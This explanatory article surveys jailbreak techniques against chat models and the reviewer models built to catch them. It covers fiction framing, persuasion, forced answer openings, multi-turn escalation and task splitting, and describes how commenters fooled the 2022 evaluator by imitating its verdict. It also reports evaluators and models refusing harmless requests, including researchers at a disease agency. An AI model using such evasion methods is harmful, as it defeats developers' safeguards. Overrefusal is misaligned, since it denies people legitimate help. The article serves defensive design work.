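# Jailbreak Prompts and the Reviewer Models That Defend Against Them

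## Safety training, jailbreaks and the idea of a second model as reviewer

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, and the best-known products built on such models are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and users have looked for ways around that training since the day ChatGPT came out. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers have responded partly with more training and partly with reviewer models. A reviewer model is a second model or classifier that judges prompts, answers or both, and can block them or pass them on for closer checking.

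### Why a refusal is a tendency and not a lock

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces refusals in the same way as any other text.

The probabilities come from training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Given the first half of a set of instructions, it usually writes the second half, whatever the instructions are for. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For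 ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) first trained the model on sample conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. People then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI trained the model further to produce the kind of reply they preferred. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

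A developer can also add a system prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of standing instructions that the model trusts more than the user's messages. But the system prompt is still text in the same stream as those messages, and the extra trust is another behavior learned in training.

*SafeThinker* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, summarises earlier analyses which found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would begin. Further into the answer, the model gives each possible next token nearly the same probability as it did before safety training. The training doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so a model that gets through the opening of an answer without refusing continues much as it would have with no safety training.

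OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that rewording or repeating a question could change ChatGPT's answer, and that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human ratings used in RLHF are inconsistent and incomplete, and that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to cover everything people use these models for. Developers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they write attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. This helps, but attackers then devise new attacks.

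### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formal version of the definition. The attacker has a harmful goal $G$ and looks for a prompt $P$ such that a judge, comparing the model's output with the goal, returns a yes:

$$\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(P),\, G) = 1.$$

Many products also put one filter on the model's input and another on its output. For those, the paper counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both filters and the output still serves $G$. This condition matters when judging a reviewer because a prompt can fool the reviewer but draw a harmless answer from the chat model, in which case the attacker gains nothing.

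Some jailbreaks work for a single request. A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. It is a far bigger problem for a developer because an attacker has to find it only once.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the hostile text comes from a third party's document, such as a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Writers use the terms inconsistently. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, applied "prompt injection" to users who type malicious instructions into an application. Bengio and colleagues use it for any input designed to get around safeguards. Their often-repeated figure, that attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time,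 is for prompt injection in that broad sense, so it is not a jailbreak rate.

The reviewer should treat a user's prompt as untrusted text to be judged, not as instructions to follow. The same message can therefore be both a jailbreak attempt on the chat model and an injection aimed at the reviewer that screens messages before they reach it.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most reviewers produce a score. OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a classifier for developers, returns a probability for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm. Developers then decide what to do with these probabilities, as *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* explains. A reviewer's threshold is the score above which it flags an item.

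Suppose a reviewer scores 1,020 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 18 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, is 50/1,000, or 5%. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags only 12 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, so recall drops to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%.

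Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better reviewer. A low false positive rate can also be misleading. At the 0.5 setting in the example, 50 of the 68 flags are wrong because harmless prompts are so much more common than harmful ones. Neither recall nor the false positive rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer that blocks everything has perfect recall.

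### Release day

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), people got around its safety features in less than a day. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a collection of the methods, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this happened "almost immediately" and that users had several working techniques by evening. Most of the techniques presented the request as fiction, acting, verse or a test of the system. Mowshowitz concluded that if a model has a capability, somebody will find a way to use it, and that tuning the outputs won't remove it.

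When ChatGPT launched, it had a second model checking text in addition to its safety training. OpenAI's launch post said the Moderation endpoint would warn about or block certain types of content, and that the company expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, the classifier looked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. Those categories don't include burglary, tax fraud or car theft, and much of what people coaxed out of ChatGPT in its first week fell outside them.

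OpenAI's visible response over the next months was more training. Willison (2023) recorded that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023. One chatbot generated attacks on another, and OpenAI added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data.

### The prompt evaluator

On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, published *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* on the forum LessWrong. It proposed that a fully separate language model should judge each prompt before it reached ChatGPT. Armstrong credited the idea and the design to Gorman.

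The user's prompt goes first to the evaluator. If the evaluator answers yes, the prompt goes on to ChatGPT. If it answers no, the user gets an error message. Another evaluator could guard the first in the same way.

They used ChatGPT as the evaluator, which they called "GPT-Eliezer", and wrapped each prompt under review in a fixed text. In it, they told the model to take on the role of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, and to have a strong security mindset. They also told it that the prompts would go to a superintelligent chatbot and that some came from a team of malicious hackers. The prompt came next, followed by a request for a yes or no and then an explanation.

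It can make sense to guard a model with a copy of itself because the copy has a different task. A framing trick presents a forbidden request as fiction or something else innocuous, so that the harmful answer looks like the appropriate thing to write next. The copy, acting as evaluator, only has to judge whether the request is safe and doesn't have to write the answer.

The post shows nine prompts. The evaluator rejected seven of them:

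- burglary advice in the form of a poem
- tax fraud explained in a joke dialect
- drug synthesis inside a story about an oracle
- a plea from a supposedly more advanced AI for a rogue AI's plans
- two versions of a stage scene in which a character is about to reveal a secret plan
- a request to imitate a computer terminal

The evaluator let through a question about the time of day and a third version of the stage scene, with every hint of bad intent removed. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledged that nine prompts were a demonstration and hardly a test, and explained that they had only limited access to ChatGPT. The reasons the evaluator gave were also worse than its verdicts. For the pleading AI prompt, Armstrong and Gorman thought only one of the reasons was any good. One commenter thought the terminal request should have passed, because pretending to be a terminal harms nobody.

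They argued that an evaluator built on a language model should get better at spotting manipulation whenever the underlying model improves, whereas a patch fixes only one vulnerability. They estimated a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week, a 70% chance that variants would still be useful for the safety of AI short of superintelligence, and a 40% chance that variants would be useful for superintelligent AI.

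### The objections in the comments

Commenters on the post found ways to fool the evaluator. Beth Barnes did so first, and the evaluator approved her text, which imitated the end of the prompt followed by a favourable verdict. Other commenters won approval with text that claimed to be a routine system test or gave the evaluator new "facts" about the character it was playing. In each case, the submitted text was made to look like part of the evaluator's own instructions or output.

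Gorman replied to Barnes that ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same prompt, so the evaluator's "yes" was arguably correct. Barnes responded with text that passed the evaluator and also drew harmful output from a raw GPT model. In effect, they disagreed about what counts as a break. The formal definition above supports Gorman's view of the first example, but not the approach.

Vladimir Nesov identified the underlying fault as sending unsafe input and authoritative instructions through the same channel. He compared it to SQL injection, a web vulnerability in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The post already had a footnote advising anyone implementing the idea to make sure first that the prompt couldn't be confused with the text around it. In the thread, Armstrong suggested retraining the model to distinguish the prompt from the instructions, with random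 marker strings around the prompt as a stopgap. Barnes doubted that the markers would work, and later evidence supports her. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), boundary markers alone did not help a guard model, while training the guard removed most of the vulnerability.

Willison had made a more general version of this objection in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. People kept proposing a first-pass AI classifier as the cure for prompt injection, but such a classifier is itself a model that reads the attacker's text. Willison was "very confident" that adding more AI was the wrong direction.

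The second objection was that the evaluator refused too much. A commenter with the username Unnamed tried four harmless prompts, including a request to retell *Beowulf* to a sitcom theme tune and a request for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the evaluator rejected them all. The sample is tiny, but none of the prompts was a borderline case. Another commenter remarked that the real Yudkowsky would tell you not to send a superintelligent AI any messages at all. By that standard, the evaluator was following its instructions when it refused, but this made it nearly useless as a filter.

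Armstrong and Gorman told the model that hackers were writing the prompts and that a superintelligence would read them. Under those assumptions, "no" is a sensible answer to nearly anything, so the wording had the same effect as a very low threshold for rejection. One commenter replaced Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" and removed the request for an explanation. The evaluator still rejected every malicious example in the post, and it accepted the handful of safe queries that the commenter tried. Someone else suggested comparing the probability of "Yes" as the first word with a set threshold, which would turn the evaluator into an ordinary scored classifier.

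Barnes concluded that OpenAI could have made its existing filter stricter at any time by adjusting the threshold. Catching more jailbreaks is therefore no evidence that a reviewer is better if it also refuses more prompts of every kind, and the post reported almost nothing about harmless prompts.

Robert Miles pointed out that the evaluator gave its verdict before its reasons, so the reasoning could not influence the verdict. The authors agreed and said they would reverse the order.

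### What became of the idea

Two years later, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Gorman also co-wrote, properly tested a successor that reverses the order. The new evaluator reasons step by step before it gives its verdict. It judges each prompt 5 times when it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 times on the much smaller LLaMa-3-8B. Each "harmful" vote counts +2, each "safe" vote counts −1, and a positive total blocks the prompt. The evaluator therefore blocks a prompt whenever more than a third of the votes are "harmful". With five votes, two are enough, since $2 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 1$.

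The attack in their tests resubmits a harmful request with random changes to spelling and capitals until some version works. With 10,000 tries, it had succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude and LLaMa versions of the evaluator each blocked all 1,045 of the successful prompts that the attack's inventors had published. The researchers also ran the attack against LLaMa-3-8B, and the evaluator blocked at least 99.8% of 1,000 prompts that had broken that model. Of 250 normal prompts, the Claude version blocked none and the LLaMa version blocked one, a question about meeting women.

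So recall was above 99% and the false positive rate was at most 0.4%, far below four wrong refusals out of four. These figures somewhat overstate the evaluator's reliability. The attack was aimed at chat models, and nobody in the study tried to fool the evaluator itself, the way the 2022 commenters had. Scrambled spelling also makes harmful requests easier to detect; the LLaMa version missed two of the 159 in their original, unscrambled wording. And the normal prompts didn't include harmless ones that look harmful, which give a reviewer the most trouble.

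Armstrong and colleagues show that LLaMa-3-8B, acting as an assistant, offered suggestions for spreading a virus. When the same model acted as an evaluator, it blocked the request and explained why. A reviewer can therefore catch dangerous requests that the same model would answer as an assistant.

Filters on inputs and outputs are now a standard recommendation, but models vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of frontier systems, though this takes much more effort than it used to. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, who work with the testing organisation FAR.AI, ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks against four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than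 75% of the time in at least one of five weapons and hacking domains. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Neither the random search nor the experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the models' responses, this result shows that the two models meet a minimum level of security but doesn't prove that they are safe.

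### What a builder has to decide

Anyone building a reviewer today faces the problems raised in that comment thread, plus several that it barely touched. The builder first needs to know the framing and completion tricks that the reviewer has to catch. A completion trick arranges text so that the forbidden answer looks like its natural continuation. The builder then has to choose what the reviewer reads. The 2022 evaluator saw only the prompt, and an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer. Finally, the builder has to write rules for what is allowed that a model can apply, and make or train a model that applies them without obeying instructions in the text under review.

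Users also explain why they are asking. A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question with the same explanation, and the reviewer can't tell which of them sent it. The builder must decide how much weight to give these explanations, and whether to verify the user's identity outside the conversation instead.

Those matters need to be settled before the builder sets the threshold and decides whether a flag leads to a refusal, a warning or a closer look. Testing comes next, and the dispute between Gorman and Barnes affects it, because a reviewer's misses matter most where the chat model would have answered. Somebody will still get through after release. The builder then has to work out how bad the failure is and fix it without refusing harmless requests, such as one about a child's birthday party.

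## Framing and completion tricks the reviewer has to catch

Besides using framing and completion tricks, attackers spread a request over several messages or seemingly unrelated conversations. New wordings appear all the time, but they exploit fairly few weaknesses, and which weakness a trick exploits largely determines where a reviewer can find evidence of it.

### Two reasons safety training gives way

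Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks that later papers usually start from. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by writing a message to which a refusal would break an innocent-looking instruction or be a very odd continuation. Wei and colleagues call one of these causes, this conflict, "competing objectives".

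The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities, such as reading a cipher or a rare language, for which it has seen no examples of refusal. It can then follow a harmful request in a cipher or rare language as competently as any other request.

To test this, they tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, which means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. When they sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. They then changed the part of some tricks that was thought to make them work. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when told to begin with an enthusiastic opening, but to only 6% when the opening was a bare greeting. It gave them to 25% when the prompt included rules against the usual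 refusal phrases, and to none when those rules were reversed. Each request counts for about three percentage points, so the smaller differences are rough.

Their evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to encoded requests 34% of the time. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 3% of the time, mostly because it couldn't read them.

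Combining tricks worked best. One combination got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 94% of the requests, and at least one method worked for each request on each model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that newer models can resist tricks one at a time but fail when the tricks are combined, because the combination lies outside their safety training. That no longer holds for every model and combination, since Timm and colleagues' random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

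Wei and colleagues could not inspect how closed models were trained, so they could confirm the two causes only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as a prominent hypothesis.

### Fiction and role-play

In a story, the most likely next words are those that suit the character and the scene. Developers also train models to follow instructions to play a character, which are harmless in themselves. Refusing means breaking character, so fiction is a case of competing objectives.

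The most effective of the popular role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tried got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of requests and from Claude v1.3 on none. Nearly all the other role-play prompts also failed on Claude, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play, so the training affected users with innocent stories too. Other jailbreak methods still worked on Claude.

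A fictional frame can't fully hide a harmful request from the reviewer, because the request must stay recognisable for the chat model to answer it. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested a trick that wraps the request in scenes within scenes. It succeeded on 49% of 100 harmful requests with Llama 3.1 8B, 63% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 86% with GPT-4.1 mini. An existing defence that only prompts the model to analyse the user's intention before answering reduced all three rates to zero.

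The answer also gives the reviewer useful evidence. A novel about a chemist may need the character to sound competent, but it doesn't need the correct quantities and temperatures. If the answer includes them, it works just as well outside the novel, and the reviewer can establish that without deciding whether anyone is really writing one.

### Hypothetical and softened wording

An attacker can also leave out the story and just reword the request, either by asking what somebody might do in principle or by replacing alarming terms with neutral ones. The request then no longer resembles those the model learned to refuse.

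Yeo and colleagues also tested PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewording a request until another model answers it. Without extra defences, it succeeded on 88% of requests with Llama, 99% with Qwen and 98% with GPT-4.1 mini. Prompting the models to analyse the intention had been enough against the nested stories, but PAIR still succeeded on 32%, 89% and 60% of requests, respectively.

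Yeo and colleagues then trained the models to do the analysis. They took 100 disguised harmful prompts and had another model write out the hidden aim of each one, using the undisguised version as a guide. They mixed these with a larger number of harmless prompts, also labeled with their intent, so that the model would learn to identify a purpose without assuming a bad one. PAIR's success rates fell to 19%, 22% and 40%. A reviewer can therefore infer some of the intent from the wording, but it will miss a good deal if it sees only a well-softened prompt. Soft paraphrases also succeeded 29% of the time in a single message in Cisco's 2026 tests of fifteen closed models.

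Softening a question changes the answer much less than it changes the question. Instructions for making something contain the same steps whether the user asked how people do it or how they hypothetically might.

Encoding a request or writing it in a cipher is an extreme form of rewording. The prompt looks strange, which helps the reviewer, but the reviewer can't tell what it says without decoding it. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A small, cheap reviewer can fall short of this standard in ways that tests in plain English won't reveal.

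### Persuasion

Some attackers leave the request unchanged and add social pressure. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), from the Wharton School and elsewhere, measured the effect of seven principles of influence drawn from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help in synthesising six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote persuasive prompts and matching control prompts of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

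Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Element added by the persuasive version | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model has already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A close tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
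| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The differences mean more than the absolute rates because, after a pilot, the researchers picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. The 51% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The researchers also warn against treating the table as a ranking, since the results depend heavily on how they worded each principle.

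The control column supports that warning. All the controls asked about the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Supposedly neutral text changed compliance by up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

The experiment updates the same group's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), in which persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% across 28,000 conversations. One of the two requests in that study was only to insult the user. Persuasion still raised compliance in 2026, but by less, which the researchers attribute to the harder request and to the newer models' reasoning, which sometimes mentioned the flattery.

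Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess is that human writing contains countless examples of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and that human raters reward cooperative answers during training. If so, persuasion is another case of competing objectives, in which learned politeness makes the model more likely to answer.

Most persuasive text doesn't affect what the answer could be used for, so a reviewer should reach the same verdict with the flattery or the deadline removed. A builder can test whether it does. False claims of authorisation are harder to judge, because a true one might make the request legitimate. Commitment, which had the largest effect, may leave nothing unusual in the final message, because the pressure comes from earlier in the conversation.

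### Openings that commit the model to an answer

Completion tricks work because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens and what problems it causes.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the corresponding base model's answers with the first words of a refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its answers.

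The weakness is visible in the probabilities. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability that the model writes $h$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is 1, so the second factor doesn't matter in ordinary use. When an attacker supplies $h_1$, the first factor no longer applies, and the result depends only on the second.

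Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful content and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those all open with a refusal, the model gets almost no training on what to do after a bad start.

Some developer interfaces, such as Anthropic's in 2024, let the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. A user of an ordinary chat window can't do this directly, but can ask for a particular opening, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, or lay out the prompt like a document whose next part would be the forbidden text.

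Qi and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. With 40 tokens supplied, the success rate dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the model's score on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The training helped less against an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening likely. On the same instructions, that attack's success rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%.

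Later work has confirmed the diagnosis and extended the repair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with one that presents the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to check a model partway through an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the model's internal state at that point. The longer the answer, the easier it is to tell from this state whether it is harmful.

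A reviewer can look for the supplied opening, or for instructions about how the answer must begin and which phrases it must avoid. These signs are weak evidence on their own, because people who want a cover letter or code give similar instructions. The harmful material comes after the opening, so a reviewer that checks answers has to read well beyond the first sentence. A reviewer built on a language model has the same weakness as the chat model. Beth Barnes used a completion trick on the 2022 evaluator, fooling it with an imitation of a favourable verdict.

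### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that whether a model detects harm does not always match whether it refuses. They examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token, at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model went on to answer the harmful ones. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

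To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues altered the model's activations directly. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal for a harmless prompt and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, its answer changed from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal could make the model refuse, but its answer to that question generally stayed no. Jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal strong.

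An earlier paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it covered. Part of its evidence that the signal represented harmfulness was that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues' results weaken that evidence, because adding either a harmfulness signal or a refusal signal can produce refusals.

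Tricks also differ in which of the model's internal signals they suppress. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three on Llama 3.1 8B. A persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Automated rewording suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both signals, so the model's internal representation of the prompt was much like that of a harmless one.

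Once the model was writing the answer, the differences shrank. Both signals returned strongly for the persona prompt and the reworded one, and more weakly for the code, but too late to change the answer. Chua and colleagues trained models so that either signal would trigger the other, both in the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of four attacks to less than a quarter of its previous level on two small models, without making them refuse harmless requests more often.

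These findings give a reviewer two reasons to look beyond the prompt: differently disguised prompts lead to answers with similar internal signals, and the chat model's activations can contain evidence that a separate reviewer misses in the text. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated reviewer model that reads text. All this work used open models, mostly small ones, and outside researchers can't repeat it on closed models because they can't see the activations.

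### Escalation over several turns

An attacker who can send several messages can start with an innocent request and make each one slightly worse than the last. After a few turns, the model's context contains several of its own cooperative answers, and another one is the natural continuation. The Wharton result for commitment, where one easier request came first, is a two-step version of this.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) has the largest comparison here between single messages and conversations. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent 30,090 single prompts to fifteen closed models and made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives success rates for six of the models.

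| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A low rate on single prompts did not guarantee a low rate in multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.4 went from under 3% on single prompts to almost 25% in conversations. Turning reasoning on halved Grok's multi-turn rate. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in conversations than on single prompts, which would be hard to explain if the conversations were simply the single prompts with more attempts. The two sets contained different attacks, so the difference between the rates isn't a clean measure of what extra turns add.

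Gradual escalation was also the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 20% across all models, while role-play was the most successful, at 30%. Much of the danger in a long conversation seems to be that the attacker can respond to a refusal by trying something else, whether or not the requests escalate gradually.

The method has other limits. Cisco tested the models without the filters and system prompts used in finished products, so the rates describe chat models with no separate reviewer. Its staff chose prompts partly because they tended to work. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing evaluation process and did not recheck them. The rates are also per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

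*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which is not one of the three chatbots and was tested on many kinds of harmful request, so it should not be read as a success rate for the biology tests. The article also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A reviewer that reacts to the subject alone would wrongly block such researchers more often.

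In an escalation attack, the last message may only ask for more detail on the third point. The evidence is in the direction of the conversation and the combined content of the answers.

### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

One way attackers split a request is to break up the sensitive words within a single message and have the model put them back together. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose which words to break up, and the resulting prompts got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of requests and from Claude v1.3 on 59%. The message still contains the whole request, so a reviewer that reads well enough can reassemble it too.

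The other way is to divide the work. An attacker who wants a malicious program asks for one ordinary component at a time, in separate conversations, and assembles the parts elsewhere. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, found this method in attackers' prompt logs. The attackers also falsely claimed to own the systems involved. The logs show that criminals use the method successfully, but not how often it fails.

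When an attacker splits a harmful task into requests spread across several conversations, the model can answer all of them without its safety training having failed. Each request is harmless on the information the model has, and a careful human expert who saw only that request would probably help too. No single prompt or answer contains the whole task, so the evidence is a pattern across sessions, such as one account asking for components that fit together, or the same unusual file names appearing in unrelated conversations. A reviewer that judges one conversation at a time can't detect that pattern. If its builder lowers the threshold until it flags the individual parts, it will also flag the programmers who ask for the same parts every day.

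## Choosing what the reviewer reads: prompt, answer or whole exchange

A reviewer can read the user's prompt, the chat model's answer, or both together. A reviewer that reads only prompts can block a request before the chat model responds, but it has to predict what the answer would have been. Reading the answer provides better evidence, but later, sometimes after the user has already read the harmful part.

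### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt shows what the user asked for, but the harm also depends on how the chat model responds. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven small and medium-sized open models (*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 2026). Another model then judged whether each answer went along with a malicious request. The prompts came from public datasets that labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% of all the prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those 509 prompts, 159 worked on only one model and 18 worked on all seven. A reviewer that reads only prompts can't tell these cases apart, so it has to block any prompt that might draw a harmful answer from the weakest model.

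The gap between 53% and 8.5% overstates how wasteful this kind of review is. In part of the data, "malicious" meant an attempted prompt injection, not a request for something harmful. Mishra and colleagues also counted refusals as safe answers, and a user loses little when a reviewer blocks a request that the chat model would have refused anyway. Users lose out when their requests look bad but would have received a useful, harmless answer, and the labels don't separate these requests from the rest.

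In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues measured how much the answer adds. They trained five reviewers on prompts with their answers, then tested them with and without the answers. For four of the reviewers, slightly more than half of the flags were wrong when they were given only the prompt, compared with 36% to 42% when they were also given the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, was close to useless without the answer but the best of the five with it. It caught 88% of the harmful cases, and 75% of its flags were right. Mishra and colleagues didn't test a reviewer trained on prompts alone, which might have done better when given only the prompt.

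### What the answer leaves out

Reading the answer exposes harm that an innocent-looking prompt hides, but some answers mean little without the question. "Yes, the second one, but use about half as much" could be advice about a cake or a poison. An attacker can cause this ambiguity deliberately by telling the chat model to answer in a code defined in the prompt.

A reviewer also can't tell whether an answer is harmful from its vocabulary alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a reviewer for answers, points out that answers about weapons, malware or drugs are often legitimate, and that harmful and harmless answers share topics and words.

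Whether an action is harmful can also depend on its circumstances. Some chat models work as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a payment system, and a reviewer can check each action before it happens. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, May 2026) compared reviewers on 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes the harmful one. In one scenario, a process on a file server is writing unusually heavily to disk, and the cautious action is to log this and wait for a person to look. Waiting is sensible if the process is a scheduled archiving job, but disastrous if it is malicious software locking thousands of files.

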